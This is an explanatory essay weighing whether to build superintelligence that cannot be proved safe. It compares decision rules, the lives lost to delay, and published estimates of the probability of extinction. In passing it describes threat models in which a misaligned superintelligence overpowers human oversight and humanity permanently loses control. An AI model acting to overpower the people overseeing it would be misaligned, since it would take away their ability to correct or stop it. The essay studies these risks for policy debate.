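# Whether to build superintelligence when it cannot be shown safe: weighing the benefits forgone against the risk

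## The decision and the rules for making it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, though many AI companies say they intend to. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why countries might accept a moratorium. Supporters hope for breakthroughs in science and medicine and much faster economic growth. Critics fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, which here means either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People could survive a loss of control, at least for a time, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe means little unless its author says which of the two it covers.

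*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That raises the question of what to do if no such demonstration is possible.

### The argument and its missing premise

One argument against building superintelligence goes like this:

1. Superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.
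2. Nobody can show beforehand that it will not.
3. Therefore nobody should build it.

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that a superintelligence cannot be proved safe. They say that to control a system, people must be able to explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and that predicting a superintelligence would take an intelligence on a par with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also think proof is out of reach. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, they give the more general reason that a proof covers an idealised machine and real machines differ from it. For example, even if an engineer proves that a program cannot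 alter a certain memory cell, an attacker can still alter it by rapidly switching the cells on either side.

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the two premises only describe the world and the conclusion is about what people should do. No surgeon can show beforehand that a patient will survive a heart bypass, but patients with advanced heart disease often have good reason to accept the operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this comparison to superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The same reasoning would also require people to build superintelligence, because nobody can show beforehand that a world without it will avoid a disaster that superintelligence would have prevented, such as an attack with a new bioweapon.

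The argument therefore needs a further premise, a rule for what to do when safety is unproved. Hunt and Yampolskiy state explicitly that with stakes this high, merely probabilistic confidence is not acceptable and companies must carry the burden of proof. With that rule, the conclusion follows, but a reader can accept both factual premises and still reject the rule.

Other opponents of building superintelligence set a limit on how much danger to tolerate and do not require proof of safety. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would break Hunt and Yampolskiy's rule but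 might well satisfy a limit of this sort.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that disaster is the default outcome, and their case does not rely on safety being unproved. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* they approve of society taking justified risks and say that demanding mathematical proof would probably not be worthwhile. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, not to one with faulty seatbelts. Because they start from a far stronger claim about the facts, they need a less demanding rule, and refuting the argument from unproved safety does not refute theirs.

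Even that stronger claim does not settle what to do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, break the book's case into four claims:

- current techniques can reach superintelligence;
- systems that developers train this way will not be aligned with human survival;
- a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight;
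- the first lethal failure would be final.

Together these claims support the conclusion that building superintelligence causes catastrophe. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty against building it also needs reasons to think that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that the treaty must come now. Barrett and colleagues judge that the book argues for these two further claims far less fully.

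They also describe the consequences of a mistake on each side. If governments refuse the treaty and the book is right, humanity dies out. A country that halts development may forgo economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that carry on. A government can leave a treaty or sign one later, but signing later helps only if the catastrophe has not already happened, and nobody can be sure of noticing the danger in time.

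### The options

People often put the choice as "build or ban". There are at least five options:

- Build now, as fast as technology and money allow.
- Never build, or forgo superintelligence. Yampolskiy takes this position in an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), where he says that a pause is not enough and that the ban has to be permanent.
- Build later. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.
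- Build more slowly, without stopping. Developers keep training new models but leave time between advances for safety work.
- Agree with others to stop. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, potentially for decades.

Framing the decision as a choice between building superintelligence and not building it leaves out how long a ban would last. Yudkowsky and Soares want a very long delay, although their proposed treaty has no end date and many readers think they want superintelligence never to exist. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that both of them would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and he calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. Under a delay, only the people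 who die during the wait lose whatever superintelligence would have given them, whereas everyone loses it if humanity never builds superintelligence.

Delay can also turn into forgoing superintelligence without anyone choosing to. If governments agree to wait until someone proves superintelligence safe, and such a proof is impossible, the wait never ends. A halt is temporary only if people can meet the condition for lifting it. The conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, for instance, are broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, neither of which requires a proof.

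The available options depend on who is choosing. A company or a country can stop its own work, but only the world as a whole can choose "never build". The closest a single government can come is to try to reach an agreement with others. A halt on superintelligence does not have to mean a halt on AI. For example, the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues keeps today's AI applications available.

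Governments can also prepare for a choice they have not yet made. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. A person could sign that request while hoping nobody ever needs the tools.

Three positions recur in this debate. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban because they expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where they work, takes the same view. Bostrom argues that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, since ageing and disease will otherwise kill them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive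 of the AI company Anthropic, argues for building more slowly. They disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how to decide, and the two disagreements are easily confused.

### Risk, uncertainty and three rules of choice

Which rule makes sense depends partly on how much people know about the outcomes. In a situation of risk, they can list the outcomes and give each a probability. An insurer who knows that an activity kills one participant in 100,000 is dealing with risk in this sense. (In everyday speech, and in much writing on AI, "risk" just means danger.)

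Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this condition from risk in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could, if pressed, estimate the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the estimate. Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and people's choices do seem to reveal such probabilities. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty.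 His answer seems right, but people must still choose, and anyone who acts will end up behaving as if some odds were true.

Under bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability falls within a range, such as 10% to 20%. A narrow range, such as 1.99% to 2%, is close to ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to complete ignorance of the odds. Knowing the range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Sunstein imagines a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake because the benefits exceed the cost throughout that range. If the benefits might instead be zero, the range alone would not be enough to decide.

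The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an operation with a 90% chance of giving a patient 20 more years and a 10% chance of killing the patient at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 years. A patient who follows the expected-value rule picks the option with the highest expected value, and so accepts the operation if the alternative is ten years without it. The rule requires a probability for every outcome and a common scale for valuing the outcomes. In its plain form, it also gives no special weight to the worst case, so this operation and a guaranteed 18 years count as equally good.

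Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner: option A brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and option B brings either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Anyone who follows maximin takes B. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it appeals to people who think they have none. When probabilities are available, it can look strange, since it favours B even if the chance of the bullet is one in ten million. What maximin recommends also depends on which options are considered. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson recommends maximin for AI, but the law he supports as a first step is far less strict than a ban: a California bill imposing basic safety requirements on developers.

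The precautionary principle is a family of rules, varying considerably in strength, that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper that questions whether general intelligence is an advantage in the long run, gives what it calls the principle's strongest formulation, on which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions against serious or irreversible harm. That label is doubtful, because Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for positive proof of safety before anyone puts a new technology to use, which is a stronger demand. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* also treats the principle as a guide to who bears the burden of proof, and says that it does not by itself entail a prohibition on building.

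### A table for comparing the rules

The table below shows where the rules differ. Its figures come from Bostrom and give the average remaining years of life for people alive today.

| Choice | If superintelligence would go well | If superintelligence would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 | 0 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 |

The 40 years is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. To get 1,400 years, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years of life (1/0.0007). The zero means that everyone dies immediately, so the table has no entry for a world in which people survive but lose control.

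The table is a teaching device, and nobody should base a policy on it. It leaves out people who might be born later, whose lives extinction would prevent. It counts a year of illness the same as a year of perfect health. It assumes that if one party decides never to build, nobody else will, though rivals could easily build anyway. It also has only two rows, so it omits the option of delay. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a full verdict would have to account for other important factors.

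## Estimating what is lost by not building

Weighing the benefits of superintelligence against the danger requires estimating how large those benefits are and how much of them people would get without it. Supporters expect gains in medicine, science, economic growth and protection against other threats. The 1,400 years in Bostrom's table depend on a medical revolution that has not happened.

### Deaths and disease

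About 62 million people die each year. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), using United Nations figures, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million for 2025. The UN projects that annual deaths will rise as the population ages, to about 123 million in 2100.

*Deaths*, a short web summary of global mortality, attributes about 75% of these deaths to noncommunicable diseases. Cardiovascular disease kills about 19.8 million people a year and cancer nearly 10 million.

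The best-known forecast of what AI could do about this is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. That period begins when developers have what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work through a computer. He expects it to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

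Amodei reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. He infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery, and that a huge supply of talent would raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

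He does not expect a hundredfold increase. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, good data are scarce, and living things are complicated. He also concedes that regulation and bureaucracy slow clinical trials, though he blames much of the delay on the need to test drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months.

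The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says, and he runs a company that sells AI. The step from discovery to treatment looks like the weakest part of his case. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* criticises him for confusing a drug's chance of passing its trials with the time those trials take. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and most AI work in biology aims to improve that rate. But even a drug certain to succeed has to go through the trials. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first of the three phases takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. Drugs against ageing could take longer to test, because people age over decades. Amodei has not changed his mind, and wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

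### Science and economic growth

Faster science would bring more than cures, and economists usually measure the wider benefit by growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Projections of growth with AI differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them with a historical trend in global growth of 2.07% a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply 2.19% with AI, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% or more by the end of the decade. Compared with the historical trend, the world economy would be about 1% larger after ten years of 2.19% growth and about eleven times as large after ten years of 30% growth.

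Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest task limits total output. In a simple version with two tasks, output is 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task that get done. If both are 1, output is 0.5. If machines do an infinite amount of the first task while people still do 1 unit of the second, output only doubles, to 1. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model explodes, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last human tasks.

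*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares three scenarios with an economy without AI. The scenarios run only to 2030 and have no probabilities attached. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the ways AI could speed up its own development, so it may understate the gains.

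Most economists expect much less growth than in the extreme scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year. Even when they had to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform all humans at many tasks and robots could do nearly all household and industrial work, their median forecast for 2050 was only 3.5%, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 1% and 7%. AI experts given the same assumption forecast 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

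The economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which is a reason to give more weight to the rapid scenario. But better software does not by itself speed up the construction of power plants.

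GDP is also an imperfect measure of what people would lose. An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and much of the new wealth might go to the rich. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But GDP also misses most of the value of a longer and healthier life, so the medical benefits must be counted separately.

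### Protection against other threats

Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is also dangerous. He expects the danger to humanity from other technologies to grow, and thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. This benefit, which he leaves out of his table, matters most to anyone who also counts the lives of future generations.

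In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes some of these other threats, including easily built nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanomachines and engineered pathogens. Researchers have already made one pathogen, mousepox, far deadlier by accident. Nielsen thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that would let a small group do catastrophic damage.

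But he also thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery. A perfectly obedient system could still do terrible harm if it obeyed a doomsday cult. He says that if superintelligence were not approaching, he would probably leave the whole problem to future generations.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds a reason why the harm might come first. Large economic gains require machines to take over the vast majority of tasks, whereas an attacker only has to break one link in the chain, for instance by hacking the financial system. Superintelligence therefore protects people only if it strengthens defences faster than it spreads the means of attack. Nobody has shown that it would, so it is hard to say whether to count this entry as a benefit or a harm.

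### What less capable AI would supply anyway

If people don't build superintelligence, they lose only the benefits it would add to those of ordinary research and less capable AI systems, which can already do a great deal. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models designed new proteins, some of which appeared to bind to their targets in laboratory tests. A pilot scheme in Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026).

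Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a protein that binds to its target must still be developed into a drug. As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The Utah system chooses from a short list of creams and gels, and a physician must approve every prescription for its first 100 patients.

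Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level general intelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass trials and then reach billions of people. Yet in his model, death rates fall as soon as developers successfully launch a more advanced system. The same obstacles would slow superintelligence. It might shorten trials by simulating the human body, but somebody would still have to check the simulations against real patients. If trials are the main bottleneck, superintelligence adds less than its supporters hope. It adds more if the bottleneck is ideas, but then less capable AI should also produce many of the cures.

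How much is lost depends on which systems a ban prohibits. Amodei's powerful AI is close to the boundary of superintelligence and may fall short of it. If a ban allowed such systems, most of the cures he predicts could arrive anyway. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues is much stricter and would limit AI to roughly today's applications, so people would lose most of what Amodei predicts for as long as the agreement lasted.

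Estimates of the loss based on economic forecasts should also exclude gains that would still be possible under a ban. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. If a ban ruled out that scenario but left the substantial one possible, the forgone gain in 2030 would be about 22% of GDP (1.32/1.083 ≈ 1.22), not 32%.

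Ordinary research would help too, though it is getting more expensive. OpenAI says in a policy paper that the cost of developing drugs doubles roughly every nine years.

### What each year of delay costs

Delaying superintelligence forgoes far less benefit than never building it. Suppose superintelligence would eventually prevent a share *s* of each year's deaths, beyond those that other medicine would prevent. If annual deaths stay near today's level, each year of delay results in about *s* × 62 million more deaths.

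Slow trials do not reduce this figure. Suppose the share of deaths prevented rises by 0.1 a year for five years, to 0.5. A one-year delay postpones each increase by a year, so 6.2 million more people (0.1 × 62 million) die in each of five years. The total is 31 million, the same as if the whole benefit had come at once, but the deaths are spread over five years.

| Share of deaths prevented (*s*) | Lives lost per year of delay | What would justify this value |
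|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 million | Other medicine supplies most of the cures, or many patients never get the new ones |
| 0.5 | 31 million | Superintelligence ends almost all deaths from cardiovascular disease and cancer |
| 1 | 62 million | Superintelligence ends all deaths, including those from ageing, accidents and violence |

A value of 0.1, equivalent to preventing about six in ten cancer deaths, fits the view that AI will mostly improve medicine at the margins. The case for 0.5 is that cardiovascular disease and cancer cause 30 million deaths a year, nearly half the total. But many of those patients are old and would soon die of something else, so to reach 0.5 superintelligence would probably have to slow ageing as well.

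Even on Bostrom's assumptions, *s* is below 1. At the death rate behind his 1,400 years, about one in 1,400 people would still die each year. That is roughly 6 million deaths in a world of 8.2 billion, so *s* would be about 0.9. His own model implies 0.97 because it starts from a death rate of one in 40 a year, about three times today's actual rate. Both figures also assume that no other medicine would have prevented any of the avoided deaths.

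To "prevent" a death here means to postpone it, and a count of lives does not measure how long the delay lasts. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to average life expectancy. In that case, someone who dies just before the new treatments arrive loses decades of life rather than centuries.

With *s* at 0.5, a ten-year delay means about 310 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. If people never build it, the loss recurs every year. If annual deaths rise steadily to the UN's projected 123 million, about 7 billion people will die between 2026 and 2100, and superintelligence might have prevented half of those deaths. Half is probably too high, since ordinary medicine and less capable AI would have had decades to improve and could prevent some of those deaths themselves.

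### Counting only the benefits of a safe system

All of these benefits depend on superintelligence being safe. If *p* is the probability of extinction, the expected loss from a year's delay is (1 − *p*) × *s* × 62 million lives. With *s* at 0.5, that is about 28 million lives if *p* is 10%, but only about 3 million if *p* is 90%. A loss of control that people survive is harder to include, because nobody knows whether a system outside human control would provide medicine.

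It is easy to discount these benefits twice for the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence goes well, so multiplying it by the chance of success already accounts for the danger, and the figure itself should not be reduced as well. The forecasts from Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, so they need the discount. Those from the Forecasting Research Institute may need a smaller one, because some of the economists mentioned existential risk and war among the reasons for their forecasts.

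Strong growth is not evidence of safety either. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky, who mainly expects the economy to keep growing by 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On that view, people would benefit from less capable AI before superintelligence killed them.

The chance of catastrophe can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build, and he wants to slow down even though he expects enormous benefits. The formula measures only what is lost by waiting, not how much safer a year of research would make the system. The benefits also affect the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal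 expected value. Larger benefits raise it.

### Is "now or never" a false choice?

Some people argue that developers should build superintelligence now, despite the risk, to save patients who will otherwise die. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity can build it later, and that a failed superintelligence would kill the same patients. They think the sick would do better with ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools for medicine, and brain preservation, in which a dead person's brain is stored until doctors can revive the person.

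If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, the case for rushing fails, because the system would almost certainly save no patients and so almost no one would die because of a delay. This argument weakens as the danger falls. At a 50% chance of extinction and with *s* at 0.5, each year of delay loses about 15 million lives in expectation. Waiting may still be right, because extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, but those who die in the meantime lose a chance of being saved.

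The reply also applies to only part of a long delay. Suppose that researchers need 20 years to make superintelligence safe, and governments wait 50. For the first 20 years, patients lose little, because the system they could have had would probably have killed them. Over the remaining 30, a safe system could have saved about 930 million lives if *s* is 0.5. If nobody can prove that a system is safe, governments will not know when the first 20 years are over, so they could easily wait too long.

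Humanity can therefore still build superintelligence later, but a 75-year-old facing a 50-year delay would not live to benefit from it. Better research and narrow AI would save some people in this position, which lowers *s*, but *s* would fall to zero only if these alternatives could do everything that superintelligence could.

Brain preservation is the only one of the three suggestions meant for people whom medicine fails to save in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely restore someone from a properly preserved brain. Nobody has yet been revived this way. Revival also depends on somebody eventually building such an AI, or on medicine learning to do it without one, so preservation offers much less hope under a permanent ban. To cover everyone who dies during a delay, hospitals would have to preserve about 170,000 brains a day.

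## Stating the risk when no test can settle it

The loss from a year's delay depends heavily on *p*, the probability of extinction. How precisely people can state *p* determines which decision rules they can use. The expected-value rule usually needs a single number, but sometimes a range is enough. People who can give neither must use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as maximin.

### What follows from a missing proof

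If nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe, nobody can put the chance of catastrophe at exactly zero. The lack of a proof rules out nothing else, so the chance could be one in a billion or 99%. Nobody has proved that catastrophe is certain either, so the initial range is everything between 0% and 100%.

Failing a test is evidence of danger only if dangerous systems fail it more often than safe ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems are dangerous, and 70% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones fail a test. Then 70 dangerous systems and 90 safe ones fail, so a system that fails has a 44% chance of being dangerous (70/160), up from 10%. If the test is instead a proof of safety, and no superintelligence can be proved safe, all 1,000 fail and the chance stays at 10%. The lack of a proof is then not evidence of danger, so anyone who thinks the danger is high needs other evidence,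 such as how existing models behave.

### Recent estimates

Many people have published estimates of the risk anyway. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gives his in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He posted his estimate on X after a colleague resigned in protest, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

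The largest survey is older, from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered the question in the table below. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the results had not been published by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts similar questions in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It had run a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade one another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the tournament's results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

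| Who | When | Event | Time limit and condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | About 50% |
| Hubinger, in Axios | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
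| Experts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | May–June 2026 | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | Median 10% |
| The same experts | May–June 2026 | The same | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Late 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Late 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |

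### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Irving and Hubinger mean the death of everyone. The question from Grace and colleagues also covers a loss of control that people survive, so the same person should give it a higher probability. The 2026 panel's event includes many disasters far short of extinction but leaves out a loss of control in which few people die. Other well-known estimates are vaguer. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports, but it is unclear what would count.

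The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. Hubinger's figure includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence within ten years. He considers the danger from existing models low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, so nearly all of his 10% must come from future systems. If he thought such systems had a 50% chance of arriving within the ten years, his figure would imply a chance of extinction above 20% once they arrive (0.1/0.5). Anyone deciding whether to build superintelligence needs this second figure, which few published estimates give.

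Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard, using nearly the same question as Grace and colleagues, and the attendees' average answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the people Grace and colleagues surveyed. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar self-selection bias among AI researchers, since many people enter the field because they believe AI can change the world.

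Some of the disagreement is real, though. In the 22-person project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, attributes such gaps to different worldviews. Concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly.

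### How little evidence lies behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have a theory of how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth, and they have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

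A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

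They conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates, which they suspect are too high. But their main argument applies equally to the low ones. The superforecasters' 0.38% is as much a guess as Irving's 50%, and a government that ignores both has no grounds for acting as if the danger were zero.

Agreement between estimates is not much better evidence, because people and machines copy one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question researchers had been asked. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls.

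A guess can also be mistaken for a measurement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if countries race, and calls the figure empirically grounded partly because between 38% and 51% of surveyed researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. The survey shows how common that opinion is among the researchers surveyed, but it does not show that they are right.

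Irving says plainly that he is not claiming precision. His 50% expresses the fact that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. Lohn shows why a single number conveys this badly. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank:

- You can be sure of only one star, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so the chance of a star could be as high as 4/6.
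- If the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is (*C*) and how strong the evidence against it is (*N*). Whatever remains out of 1 counts as ignorance, and the probability of catastrophe is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who answers *C* = 0.25 and *N* = 0.75 claims to know everything relevant, while one who answers *C* = 0.001 and *N* = 0.003 claims to know almost nothing, yet both answers give a probability of 25%. The method cannot create evidence, and Lohn concedes that *C* and *N* are still guesses, but it shows whether an expert's 25% rests on knowledge or on ignorance.

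### When a range is enough

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes bounded uncertainty, where people know the range of possible outcomes, from "pure" uncertainty, where they don't know even the range. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation but does occur. For bounded uncertainty he recommends break-even analysis, which checks whether the decision would change anywhere in the range. In his example, a technology costs $500 million and its benefit is at least $600 million, so the benefit exceeds the cost throughout the range.

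For superintelligence, the figure to check against is the break-even risk. Suppose that the chance of extinction lies between 0.38% and 50%, the lowest and highest estimates in the table. The result then depends on what the decision-maker values:

- Bostrom's table implies a break-even risk of about 97%, so the whole range favours building.
- Someone who gives great weight to future generations might have a break-even risk of 0.1%, and the whole range would favour not building.
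- With a break-even risk of 10%, the range decides nothing.

People with very different values can therefore each reach a firm answer without agreeing on the danger. But the range of risk estimates is made up of guesses, and the true risk could lie above or below all of them. Setting a real upper limit would require evidence that superintelligence is unlikely to cause extinction, and setting a real lower limit would require evidence that it could well do so.

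Break-even analysis also fails if the range is too wide. Sunstein gives the example of a technology whose costs might be anything from zero to human extinction, and whose benefits might be anything from zero to trillions of dollars. He calls it essentially arbitrary to get around this by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal.

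The answer also depends on how people divide the outcomes. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the principle gives a 50% chance of catastrophe. If they are "extinction", "survival without control" and "success", the chance of catastrophe rises to 67% without any new evidence.

### Does every choice reveal a probability?

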